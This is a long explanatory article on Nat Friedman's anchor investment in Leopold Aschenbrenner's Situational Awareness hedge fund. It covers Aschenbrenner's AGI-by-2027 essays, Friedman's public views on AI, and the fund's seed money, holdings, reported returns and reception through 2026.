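# Nat Friedman's backing of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund

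## The essays, the fund and its four backers, 2023 to June 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, announced that he was starting an investment firm with money from four technology investors: Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub; Daniel Gross, Friedman's investing partner; and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Aschenbrenner described their money as "anchor investments", large early commitments that help a new fund start and attract others. The firm became Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund (a private fund, for wealthy people and institutions, that may borrow money and bet on falling prices). It shares its name with "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page series of essays that Aschenbrenner published the same month, in which he argued that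 artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, could arrive by 2027, and that the US government would end up running its own AGI project.

The public learned of the backing from Aschenbrenner and a friend of his. On 4 June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *Leopold Aschenbrenner — 2027 AGI, China/US super-intelligence race, & the return of history*, an interview of more than four hours about the essays, and named the four investors in his opening remarks. Aschenbrenner gave the same list on his personal website and again in a first-person biography on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for a seminar that September, *Situational Awareness* (2024). Patel introduced his guest as "my friend Leopold", and Fortune (2026) reported that the two had shared an office. The podcast introduction is therefore Aschenbrenner's account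 passed on by someone close to him, rather than independent confirmation.

### The people and how they met

By 2024 Friedman had left GitHub and was investing in AI companies with Gross. After backing Aschenbrenner, both men went to Meta, where Friedman led AI products. Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that Gross helped run the company's AI infrastructure team.

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. In 2022 he worked at the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a brainstorming document on safety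 with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him over a memo he wrote criticising its security. OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason.

Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, wrote that Friedman and Aschenbrenner "reportedly connected" in 2023 after Friedman read one of Aschenbrenner's blog posts. She did not identify the post, the original report, or which of them wrote to the other first. She also wrote that Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner earlier, in 2021, at a dinner that a mutual connection arranged so they could discuss shared interests. Aschenbrenner had also written for *Works in Progress*, a magazine that Stripe funds.

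Friedman committed to Aschenbrenner before the public had read the essays, although later accounts tend to treat the essays as the cause of the investment. Patel named the four anchor investors on the day the essays came out. The legal entity was older still. kiankyars (2026), a blogger who pieced together the fund's history from company records and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), dates its creation to 6 May 2024, about a month after the firing and a month before publication. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, an article for CNBC, wrote that Aschenbrenner turned his "rising fame" into seed capital by July 2024, but that cannot be right for the four anchor investors. Friedman may well have seen a draft or heard the argument in conversation, but no public account establishes either.

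### What the essays argue

Aschenbrenner starts by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. According to the chapter abstracts on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page, the computing power used to train the largest models grows by about half an OOM a year, roughly tripling. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, which adds about another half an OOM a year. The two gains multiply to about one OOM a year, or a tenfold increase every year and a ten-thousandfold increase over four years.

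He then converts computing power into ability. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a step Aschenbrenner compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. If the trends continue, he expects another jump of that size by 2027, so he calls AGI by then "strikingly plausible". In the podcast he was slightly looser, telling Patel that models would outdo most college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and match the smartest experts by 2027 or 2028. The forecast depends heavily on the comparison with schoolchildren. Engineers can measure growth in computing power fairly directly, but predicting how much ability the next ten-thousandfold increase will produce is a matter of judgement.

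Aschenbrenner's forecast also relies on what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has and turn a chatbot into an agent that can work through a long task. His main example in the podcast is thinking time. GPT-4 could usefully reason for a few hundred tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one after another), or about three minutes of thought at a human pace of 100 tokens a minute. A model that could stay coherent for millions of tokens would have the equivalent of months of working time on a single problem. Patel objected that the internet has plenty of text for learning to answer questions but little that would teach a model to carry a project through as a colleague does. He also asked why deliberate reasoning should come easily to models when evolution took so long to produce it. Aschenbrenner answered that models might need to learn only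 a few habits, such as planning and noticing their own mistakes. He said this could take from six months to three years, which is a wide enough range to shift the date of AGI noticeably.

All this requires hardware, and here the essays begin to resemble an investment case. Aschenbrenner gave Patel these rough figures for the largest training cluster, the collection of chips on which a company trains its biggest model:

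| Year | Power | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10 megawatts | 25,000 Nvidia A100s | about $500 million |
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | equivalent of 100,000 newer H100s | billions |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 1 million H100s | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 10 million H100s | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 100 million H100s | $1 trillion |

Power use in this table rises tenfold every two years, the same half an OOM a year as before. The cluster in the last row would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that AGI would come with a cluster of about 10 gigawatts. He expected one in 2028, but thought companies might build it sooner. Patel questioned whether anyone could build on that scale, and cited Mark Zuckerberg's view that energy would hold AI back. Aschenbrenner replied that the industry was already planning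 for 10 gigawatts and that revenue would pay for it. He said that if a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 300 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, the add-on alone would bring in around $100 billion a year.

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Companies could run hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI and set them to work on AI research, which he expects would compress a decade of progress in algorithms, five orders of magnitude or more, into a year or less. This requires researchers' labour to be the main limit on progress in algorithms. If the main limit is instead the computing power needed to run experiments, adding automated researchers helps much less. He regards controlling superintelligent systems as an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and thinks it could go badly wrong if the transition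 is that quick.

Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence would give whoever holds it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China is still in the race. He says the leading American laboratories treat security as an afterthought and are in effect handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. Protecting the algorithms and trained models from a foreign intelligence service would take an immense effort, which he does not think is under way. He concludes that no startup can handle superintelligence, and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of AGI project, which he calls "The Project".

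Aschenbrenner's essays combine a forecast about technology with a national-security programme. The forecast is AGI by about 2027, superintelligence soon after, and an enormous build-out of chips and power plants along the way. The programme is to lock down the laboratories, stay ahead of China and bring the state into the work. He phrases the government project as a prediction, but he plainly thinks the alternative is worse. A reader can accept either the forecast or the programme without the other, for instance by expecting AGI in 2027 but wanting Washington kept well away from it, or by wanting the laboratories better guarded while thinking AGI is decades off. An investor needs to believe only in the build-out, which can raise the share prices of power companies and chipmakers whether or not AGI arrives on schedule.

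### Why a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner described his new firm on the podcast as a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank, according to an early article in the technology publication The Information. The same article said the firm would "back startups" and cited his personal website for the names of the investors. *jeffreycaruso's Shortform* (jeffreycaruso, 2024), on the forum LessWrong, reproduces that passage. The wording suggests a venture fund, which buys stakes in young private companies and holds them for years. That would have been the obvious vehicle for a 22-year-old with a theory about AI, and Friedman and Gross already invested in startups. But Aschenbrenner's biography on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page mentions only an investment firm focused on AGI.

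Another investor in the fund, the manager of a large hedge fund, asked Aschenbrenner why he had not chosen venture capital. The investor recalled to Goldman that Aschenbrenner said AGI would affect the world economy so much that only "the most liquid markets in the world" would let him take full advantage of it. A liquid market is one where an investor can buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. A startup can take in only so much money at a time, and a stake in it is hard to sell. Shares in listed companies trade every day, and those companies include the power producers and chipmakers needed for a build-out on the scale of the table above. A hedge fund can also bet against companies that AI might ruin by selling their shares short, which makes money if the price falls.

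The choice also fits his view of many AI startups. He told Patel that he was "really bearish" on companies that build products on top of existing models, because much stronger models would arrive and make those products pointless. He thought there was an opportunity because markets had not yet taken AGI into account. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said in the same interview. The firm would assume that AGI and superintelligence would arrive before the end of the decade, and he accepted that it would not do well if that was wrong.

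Situational Awareness calls itself a "global equity investor" on its website, and its main business from the start was trading in public markets. The Information's description later became partly accurate. With Intelligence's *Focus on AI companies fuels fastest-growing hedge fund managers in industry's history* describes how the fund came to hold private companies alongside its listed shares.

### The seed money

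Friedman has not disclosed how much he invested. The seed money is reported as $225 million, but accounts differ on who provided it. Son gives the figure as a "reported" total from all four backers. *Situationally Unaware* (2026), a newsletter from the data company Valyu, first attributes the whole sum to the Collisons, and further down to the four backers plus Graham Duncan, an investor who later advised the fund. The Collisons-only version looks like a mistake, because one of the two CNBC articles the newsletter cites for it is Son's, which names all four backers. Son does not say who first reported the figure.

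The $225 million figure is plausible as an order of magnitude. With Intelligence puts the fund's starting size at "a few hundred million dollars". The fund's first 13F filing, a quarterly US disclosure of certain holdings by large investment managers, showed $254.8 million in six listed companies at the end of 2024. That sum doesn't confirm the $225 million, because it leaves out cash and any private holdings and may include money from people who joined after the original four backers. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the four invested equal amounts, which would have been about $56 million each.

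It is also unclear when the backers paid in their money. According to Son, Aschenbrenner was raising it by July 2024, while Situational Awareness gives September 2024 as its founding date. kiankyars found that the fund's first fundraising notice to the SEC, dated 23 September, listed no sales of interests to investors yet, and a later amendment dates the first sale to 1 November. The "anchor investments" of June were therefore probably promises to invest, unless the backers paid into some other entity first.

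Friedman's terms are not public either. The SEC notices give the total raised and the number of investors without naming them. They set a minimum investment of $5 million, but managers often waive such minimums, so Friedman may have invested less. In the management firm's March 2026 registration, kiankyars found Aschenbrenner, his director of research and his chief operating officer listed as owners, alongside a general partner that Aschenbrenner controls, but not Friedman. He most likely invested in the fund without taking a share of the firm that runs it, although the form would not show a stake of under 5 per cent or a private agreement on fees. No one has established whether the money was Friedman's own or came from the fund he ran with Gross. Aschenbrenner lists the two men separately, which hints that they invested personally, but he could have done so out of courtesy to two partners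 who had invested together.

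## What Friedman said about AI, and what the investment implies

Friedman has said little publicly about why he invested, so any account of his reasons has to rely on his general comments about AI. The source closest in time is Stratechery's *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (2024), published on 13 June 2024, nine days after Aschenbrenner's essays. Stratechery is a technology newsletter by the analyst Ben Thompson. This was his seventh interview with the two investors, and he warned readers that they might own stakes in the companies discussed. Stratechery's index of their appearances, *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, lists the subjects as Apple's developer conference, the possibility of a bubble and the outlook for AI. Nobody mentioned Aschenbrenner, his essays or his fund. AGI came up once, when Gross said the market looked "pretty AGI-pilled" based on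 Nvidia's share price.

### The interview of June 2024

"We're in a bubble, in my opinion, no question," Friedman told Thompson, pointing to the funding rounds and the amount of capital AI was consuming. But he also called AI "a huge revolution" and said that bubbles hurt the investors who lose money but leave something useful for everyone else. His example was Webvan, an online grocer of the dot-com years that used up its capital building automated warehouses before enough people shopped online. Some of its staff went on to found Kiva Systems, which made warehouse robots. Amazon later bought Kiva and put tens of thousands of its robots to work.

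Gross asked Friedman what might cause a slowdown, and he gave two answers. One was that the next models might disappoint, with GPT-5 feeling more like "GPT-4.5". Researchers expect a model's performance to follow a roughly straight line when plotted against computing power or data on logarithmic scales. Friedman said the line could bend because more data stopped making the models more intelligent, or because the labs ran out of data from which the models could learn anything new. It could also bend because the two or three companies working at that scale botched their training runs, which even the best of them had done before.

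His other answer was that models might keep improving without bringing in enough money to pay for the next round of construction. Friedman asked why a company would spend $100 billion on a cluster if its AI products could not bring in more than five or six billion. He suggested watching the revenue from Microsoft's Copilot assistant as an early warning. Nine days earlier, Aschenbrenner had used Microsoft's Office customers to show how AI revenue could reach $100 billion a year. Friedman said AI had to bring in revenue from applications, and that it was not yet fully clear it would.

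Friedman expected spending to hold up through 2025, because the big companies had already placed their orders, but he was less sure about 2026, when he could imagine a "small winter". Thompson thought this too relaxed and reminded him how far technology had fallen in 2001 and 2002. Friedman replied that none of the large companies had staked its existence on AI. Meta could use spare chips to rank videos and improve its advertising, and researchers would take the rest, because they had more ideas than computing power to test them. He called it "guaranteed" that AI would be far better in five years, but said nobody knew the shape of the curve in between.

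Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the shape of that curve. It assumes roughly a tenfold gain every year up to 2027, so a flat year or two could push AGI well past his date even if Friedman's five-year view came true. Aschenbrenner told Patel that AI might stagnate for a year for lack of data, and that the firm had to be able to survive a few wrong calls of that kind. Friedman did not say how likely he thought a pause was.

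Friedman's remark about researchers is also relevant to the essays' most dramatic prediction, a jump from AGI to superintelligence in a year or so. If the labs already have more ideas than they can test, automated researchers might mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the essays that computing power for experiments is a major bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers would get around it by using that power perhaps ten times as effectively. Friedman made the remark in passing, to explain why the chips would not sit idle, and did not apply it to automated research.

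The two men were closer on how much of existing models' ability was going unused. Friedman saw a "massive capability overhang" and was shocked by how little anyone had built with it, a view similar to Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling. But Friedman was cautious about how easily that ability could be drawn out, because of his experience with natbot, a small program he had built that used GPT-3 to browse the web and act on web pages. He expected a large improvement when he swapped in GPT-4 but saw only a small one, which he put down to a lack of browsing examples in the training data. On that view, companies have to teach agents one kind of work at a time, and progress depends on how fast they can produce good examples, whereas Aschenbrenner hoped that a few general habits would be enough.

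Friedman saw several ways to improve models, including training on video, generating examples of reasoning, and giving a model more time to think. He said they did not all have to succeed, because any one of them would bring much more intelligence.

### His views before and after the investment

Friedman had been more doubtful about scale a year earlier. In an interview that Patel released on 22 March 2023, he said the field was "definitely in this realm of diminishing returns from scale". He guessed that GPT-4 had cost about a hundred times as much to train as GPT-3, and said it was clearly not a hundred times as capable. He was answering Patel's question about which part of the AI story was too optimistic, and he protested that he was being made to argue against something he was "very bullish about". His point also weakens the essays' argument less than it seems to, since Aschenbrenner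 already expects each step up in ability to take a huge multiple of computing power.

In the same interview, Friedman said he had no confidence that a trillion-dollar model would be much more valuable than a $100 billion one, or that anyone would need to spend so much when researchers could find cheaper methods. He meant the cost of training one model, whereas the trillion dollars in Aschenbrenner's projections is the cost of building a whole cluster. Aschenbrenner put the cost of GPT-4's cluster at about $500 million and said the commonly quoted $100 million was only the price of renting it for the training run. At that ratio, a trillion-dollar cluster would train a model costing roughly $200 billion, which is much closer to Friedman's $100 billion than to his trillion.

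Friedman and Aschenbrenner had much in common in their views on AI risk. Friedman told Patel that he had "increasing worries" about safety, though not in the short term, and that these concerned misuse and something like industrial accidents. He believed AI could bring tremendous benefits with a small chance of really bad outcomes, and expected any solution to be largely technical. He had put money into alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and was puzzled that nobody was building alignment tools in the open. Aschenbrenner also treats alignment as a technical problem.

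By 2026 Friedman sounded much more like the essays. On 30 April the Collison brothers interviewed him and Gross, both by then at Meta, at Stripe's annual conference. The four men were the fund's anchor investors, but none of them mentioned it in the session, which Stripe transcribed as *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. Patrick Collison opened by saying it was day 120 of the "singularity", the point at which AI begins to improve itself and change becomes very hard to predict. Friedman agreed that "we are in the singularity", but said it was the slow part, because people at the labs still had to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep. He said the main project at every AI lab was to remove people from that process, and he expected progress to speed up once they managed it.

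This is close to Aschenbrenner's account of automated AI research. In June 2024 Friedman had named computing power as the limit on experiments, and by 2026 he was stressing the limits of human researchers. It is hard to infer from this later view what he believed when he invested, because nearly two years of progress separated the two conversations and he now had a job at a company trying to build such systems. The winter he had allowed for had not come either, and Gross put worldwide capital spending on computing at just under 1 per cent of global GDP.

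He kept some of his earlier caution. He told the Collisons that models "are what they eat", and that many fields still lacked the data that had made models good at software. He also called AI agents "quite unsafe", because anyone who could get a well-crafted message to one could take control of it, and he kept his own agent away from any inbox that strangers could write to. He did not give his own date for AGI in any of these three interviews. The closest he came was saying in 2026 that even the most pessimistic people in the field were thinking of 15 or 20 years.

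### What the money implies about the forecast

There is a good case that the investment endorsed Aschenbrenner's forecast. Aschenbrenner announced the firm alongside the essays, gave it their title (as Son noted), and presented it as a bet on their timetable. The fund's pitch still centres on a dated forecast, judging by the November 2026 investor letter that Dina (2026) reported on in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

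Friedman's money also helped the firm start, and his name lent credibility to a 22-year-old who had never managed money. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wanted the firm to be "a brain trust on AI", able to speak publicly and advise important people, so its backers were helping to fund that work as well as its investments. Friedman probably would not have done this if he had thought the essays were foolish.

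All this suggests that Friedman took the forecast seriously, but it doesn't show that he thought it likely, because a bet with a large enough payoff can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose the fund would return 100 times the money, the figure Aschenbrenner had floated to Patel, if markets priced in AGI, and lose everything otherwise. A 1 per cent chance of success would be enough to break even on average, and a 3 per cent chance would triple the stake in expectation, even though the investor would lose everything 97 times out of 100.

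The answer depends heavily on the payoff:

| Return if the bet succeeds | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed to triple the stake in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the money | 1% | 3% |
| 20 times | 5% | 15% |
| 5 times | 20% | 60% |

Nobody outside the deal knows what return Friedman had in mind, but he would have wanted better than break-even, since he could have put the money into other AI companies. However, a fund that holds shares in real businesses rarely loses everything. If it kept half its money in the bad cases, Friedman would break even with only about a 0.5 per cent chance of a 100-fold payoff. That figure is the chance that markets come to expect AGI while the fund holds the right shares, which is not quite the chance of AGI itself. Markets could come to expect AGI in a wave of enthusiasm without AGI arriving, and the fund could miss the gains by getting its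 timing wrong. The investment is therefore consistent with Friedman thinking AGI by 2027 was anything from nearly certain to unlikely but worth betting on.

Friedman may also have been backing Aschenbrenner himself more than his forecast. An investor with Friedman's habits could easily do that without making up his mind about 2027. He told Patel in 2023 that he had "a relatively low activation energy to try something", and that many of the things he jumped into did not work. He preferred the uneven results of one person with excellent judgement to the average that a committee produces. He also said the world was not efficient, so good opportunities could be in plain sight. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that markets had missed AGI because small groups of people in San Francisco could see some things coming before everyone else, as he said they had with COVID.

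The trade does not require believing the whole forecast either. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the order of the bets was critical. Nvidia was the obvious first bet because AI made up a large part of its business. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, got only a few per cent of its revenue from AI. By 2024 the opportunity was widening to TSMC, memory makers and power companies. Google would become interesting once its AI revenue was large enough to move its share price. A bet against bonds would come much later, on the expectation that explosive economic growth would drive up interest rates.

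The early bets pay off as long as companies keep buying AI hardware, while the later ones depend on something like AGI. Friedman had good reason to expect the buying to continue. He told Thompson that Nvidia and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, were already making money, and that he would be surprised if the big companies cancelled their 2025 orders.

When Friedman described a bubble, he was talking mainly about funding rounds and the cost of the build-out, which is compatible with backing a fund whose founder thought AI was still underpriced. A hedge fund can also sell out of an overheated market or bet against it. Gross told Thompson that AI seemed almost overheated in some respects and too cheap in others. The danger for such a fund is bad timing. Patel reminded Aschenbrenner of investors who had been right about the internet but missed the gains because they bought and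 sold at the wrong moments. Aschenbrenner answered that "not blowing up is task number one and two".

### National security and open source

Friedman's backing of the fund is even weaker evidence that he supports Aschenbrenner's policy programme, in which AI laboratories lock down their secrets and the government takes a leading role. That programme could hurt the fund. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the firm would have to "get it right on nationalization", since a government takeover could cause heavy losses for an investor holding the wrong shares.

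Friedman's background is in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. He helped found GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, and later ran GitHub. In 2023 he told Patel that it was probably better on the whole for more people to tinker with AI models, "at least in their current state". He had just been running a version of Meta's LLaMA on his laptop. He expected capable models to spread widely because the data was mostly public, the chips were commodities and the best training methods would fit on a couple of sheets of paper.

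Friedman did think companies had good reason to protect those methods. He reasoned that if a training run cost $100 million, a trick that made it 50 per cent more efficient was a $50 million secret. He had asked traders at a successful hedge fund what would happen if their best trader spent ten minutes a month describing month-old strategies in public. They told him profits would fall by about 80 per cent within a year. But he doubted that AI labs could keep secrets as hedge funds do, because the secrets were simple, the researchers came from an academic culture of publishing, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Staff from rival labs even lived together, which Patel compared to Oppenheimer sharing a house with someone working on the Soviet bomb. Friedman thought the labs were a long way from "hedge fund or Manhattan Project territory" and that their secrets would probably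 not last long.

Aschenbrenner agrees that the labs leak, and treats the leaks as a national emergency. Friedman joked that the labs would have to get everybody their own house and move to Connecticut, but he was predicting what would happen and did not argue against better security. He also said that his opinion on open source in AI had been changing, and he estimated that the model on his laptop was not quite as good as GPT-3. He could have decided by June 2024 that much stronger models needed guarding, but there is no public evidence that he did.

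Friedman has made no known public statement on the essays' security programme, whether on locking down the labs, racing China or putting the government in charge. When security came up at the Stripe conference in 2026, he talked about software bugs. He said AI models had found flaws that had sat for decades in heavily used open-source code, and he expected constant hacking for a while. He thought defenders would eventually have the advantage, because they could use the same models to check their software before releasing it. Gross mentioned China when he compared the arrival of cheap machine intelligence to the country's entry into the World Trade Organization. Patrick Collison offered open-source models as one of three topics, but Gross chose to talk about the appearance of data centres.

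Friedman's employer, Meta, has taken a public position on who should have superintelligence. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that humanity has made the most progress by "putting power in people's hands", and that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone. He expects superintelligence to matter more for invention than for automation, and thinks more powerful tools will give each person a greater say in the future. This vision is very different in spirit from a high-security government project, but Friedman may not share it just because he works for Zuckerberg. It also leaves the question of security open, since a company can let everyone use a model while tightly guarding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

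## Growth and public reaction, June 2024 to June 2026

The public got its first real look at the fund's performance in August 2025. The fund had grown to more than $1.5 billion and had made 47 per cent after fees in the first half of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. Over the same six months, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained about 6 per cent, and technology hedge funds gained about 7 per cent. Opalesque's *Billions Flow to AI Hedge Funds as Talent Wars Intensify* (2025) carried the same figures for the fund on 16 August.

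A second Journal report followed in June 2026. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, it put the fund's gains at roughly 200 per cent in 2025, roughly 270 per cent in the first five months of 2026, and more than 1,000 per cent after fees since launch. The Journal got these numbers from unnamed people familiar with the fund, and hedge funds do not have to publish their returns. The numbers are at least consistent with one another, as the growth of $100 invested at the start of 2025 shows:

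| Date | Reported gain | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 47% in six months | $147 |
| End of December 2025 | about 200% over the year | about $300 |
| End of May 2026 | about 270% in five months | about $1,110 |

Nobody has reported whether Friedman invested at the start, kept his money in the fund and paid ordinary fees. If he did, his stake was worth about eleven times his original investment by the end of May 2026.

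Investment gains explain only part of the fund's growth. At the rate in the table, $1.5 billion in mid-2025 would have become about $11 billion by the end of May 2026, but the Journal put the fund at more than $20 billion. Money from new investors, and the gains on it, would account for the rest. The research firm With Intelligence estimated the fund at just over $15 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *AI-focused managers deliver fastest asset growth in hedge fund industry history* (2026). The two estimates may differ because they come from different dates. The fund was gaining about 30 per cent a month, so it could have grown from $15 billion to nearly $20 billion in one month.

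One of the new investors was Jane Street, a large trading firm that rarely invests with outside managers. A spokesperson told Goldman that the others included West Coast founders, endowments and family offices, which manage rich families' money. The spokesperson also said that Aschenbrenner had put almost all of his own net worth into the fund.

### What the fund bought

The fund bought shares in companies that stood to profit from the AI build-out, mainly chipmakers, power producers and data-centre operators, and sold short companies in industries that AI might leave behind. Its filing for June 2025 showed stakes in the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom, the power producer Vistra, and Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the largest disclosed holding in the filing of February 2026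 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. By then the fund had also bought or added to stakes in the cloud company CoreWeave and the Bitcoin miner Cipher Mining. Bitcoin miners appealed to AI investors because their sites already had large electricity supplies and could be converted to run AI models.

Goldman concluded from these filings that Aschenbrenner was betting on electricity and computing power rather than on the companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic. But the Journal reported three months later that Anthropic made up about 20 per cent of the portfolio and was one of the fund's most profitable investments. The fund had invested during Anthropic's February 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion.

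The filings did not show this because a 13F covers only certain securities that trade in the United States. It leaves out short sales, cash, borrowed money, stakes in private companies such as Anthropic, and shares listed abroad, such as the shares of the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix that the fund reportedly bought in late 2024. Managers must list options they have bought on US shares, so Goldman was only partly right when it wrote that 13Fs omit derivatives. The fund's filing for the first quarter of 2025 showed about $459 million in Intel call options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price.

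A 13F lists an option at the value of the shares it covers, not the price the manager paid for it, so the fund probably spent far less than $459 million on that bet. The $5.5 billion of US holdings in the February 2026 filing is a poor guide to the fund's size, because it may overstate what the fund had spent on US shares for the same reason, and it leaves out some of the fund's best investments.

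Small investors copied the positions the fund disclosed in its filings. In early 2026 the trading platform Autopilot began letting users mirror them, and in May shares in the solar company T1 Energy rose more than 20 per cent in a day after the fund revealed a stake. Managers have up to 45 days after the end of a quarter to file, so people who copied the fund were using an old list, which also left out its Anthropic and SK Hynix holdings and its short positions.

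### Friedman's move to Meta

In June 2025 The Information reported that Meta was in advanced talks to hire Friedman and Gross and to buy out part of NFDG, their venture capital fund, which was worth billions of dollars on paper. Gross was then at Safe Superintelligence, an AI company he had co-founded with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Meta hired both men, giving Friedman a senior job, and CTech wrote that the company was also reportedly taking a stake in NFDG.

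Mark Zuckerberg confirmed in an internal memo on 30 June, obtained by Fortune (2025), that Friedman would lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs with Alexandr Wang, former head of the data company Scale AI. Friedman would run its work on AI products and applied research. He kept the product side when Meta split the organisation into four teams that August, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Mann and Huang's January 2026 organisation chart, in *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, still listed him as co-leader.

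His main known product there is Muse, an AI assistant for consumers. In October 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published 龙's *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*, a summary of an interview with Wang about the product. According to the summary, Wang said that if one person's point of view ran through the whole of Muse, it was Friedman's. Friedman had been the first person in the lab to use OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, heavily, and Wang described his reaction as somewhere between terror and ecstasy. In February 2026 both men wrote memos to Meta's board about such agents, and the team had a prototype within a couple of weeks.

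The same article lists Friedman among those who helped draft Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence". If that is right, he has a closer tie to Zuckerberg's vision of superintelligence for everyone than his job alone would give him.

Friedman very probably still works at Meta in December 2026. The latest evidence is a 6 November article, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026), which reports that Conductor's chief executive said his team would work with Friedman and Wang at the lab. The article does not give Friedman's title.

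### The MatX round

Friedman's ties to Aschenbrenner seem to have outlasted the move. On 24 February 2026 MatX, which designs chips for language models, announced a $500 million funding round led by Jane Street and Situational Awareness. MatX listed "Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman's fund" and both Collison brothers among the participants. Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026) named the fund as NFDG. All four men had agreed to back Aschenbrenner 20 months earlier.

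The round is good evidence that the group still invested in the same circles, but much weaker evidence of what Friedman himself decided. He had been at Meta for almost eight months, and no public account identifies who was making NFDG's decisions by then. The investment may also have followed from an earlier one. MatX had previously raised more than $100 million from a group that included many of the same backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup MatX raises $500M to speed up large language models* (2026), and early investors often put in more money to keep their share from shrinking. The round also doesn't show whether Friedman still had money in Aschenbrenner's fund.

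### Reactions to the essays and the fund

Most of the public reaction was about Aschenbrenner rather than his backers. Journalists usually mentioned Friedman only in a sentence about the seed money.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called the essays "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". He told Goldman that he first thought "Oh man, another one", but came to think a general or national-security official would read this one and conclude that it called for action. A longtime specialist in AI governance told her that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs and packaged it very well. That is a fair point about originality, but it also supports the essays' claim to describe what insiders believed, though it doesn't show that the insiders were right.

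Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, defended the fund as a "theory of change". Douglas argued that by investing on his forecast, Aschenbrenner was showing how strongly he believed it and getting people in finance to listen. The money does suggest that Aschenbrenner was sincere, particularly as it included nearly all of his own wealth. But he could still be wrong, and someone who owns AI shares also gains when other people become more optimistic about AI.

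Graham Duncan, an investor who became an adviser to the fund, compared it to the few people who foresaw the collapse of subprime mortgages before 2008. He thought Aschenbrenner and his director of research, the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, had an advantage as insiders building a fund around what they knew. His main example was January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and investors sold AI shares in a panic. Duncan said the two men were already following DeepSeek, judged the sell-off an overreaction and bought. Hedgeweek reports that the fund lost money in the sell-off before recovering. That fits Duncan's account, since a fund that buys during a fall can still lose on what it already owns.

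Duncan was not a neutral judge, since he had his own money in the fund, but he conceded that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong". Other observers wondered whether the early results owed more to luck than to skill. The Intel options, for instance, looked prescient only after the US government invested in Intel in the summer of 2025 and Nvidia then took a $5 billion stake. A rising market alone could not explain the fund's lead over other technology hedge funds, but a few concentrated bets can produce such a lead through skill or luck, and 18 months is too short to tell which.

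Former colleagues were more worried about Aschenbrenner's inexperience. One, who had since founded a company, told Goldman they would not invest with someone so young and new to managing money "unless I felt there was really strong governance in place". Aschenbrenner's supporters could point to the fund's returns and to the experience of the people around him. Shulman had worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, and Situational Awareness later hired executives from Goldman Sachs and Citadel. But high returns don't prove that a fund is well governed, because good controls matter most when bets go wrong. The fund's controls were tested in July 2026, when, as Fortune reported, Aschenbrenner spent a week trying to keep it afloat.

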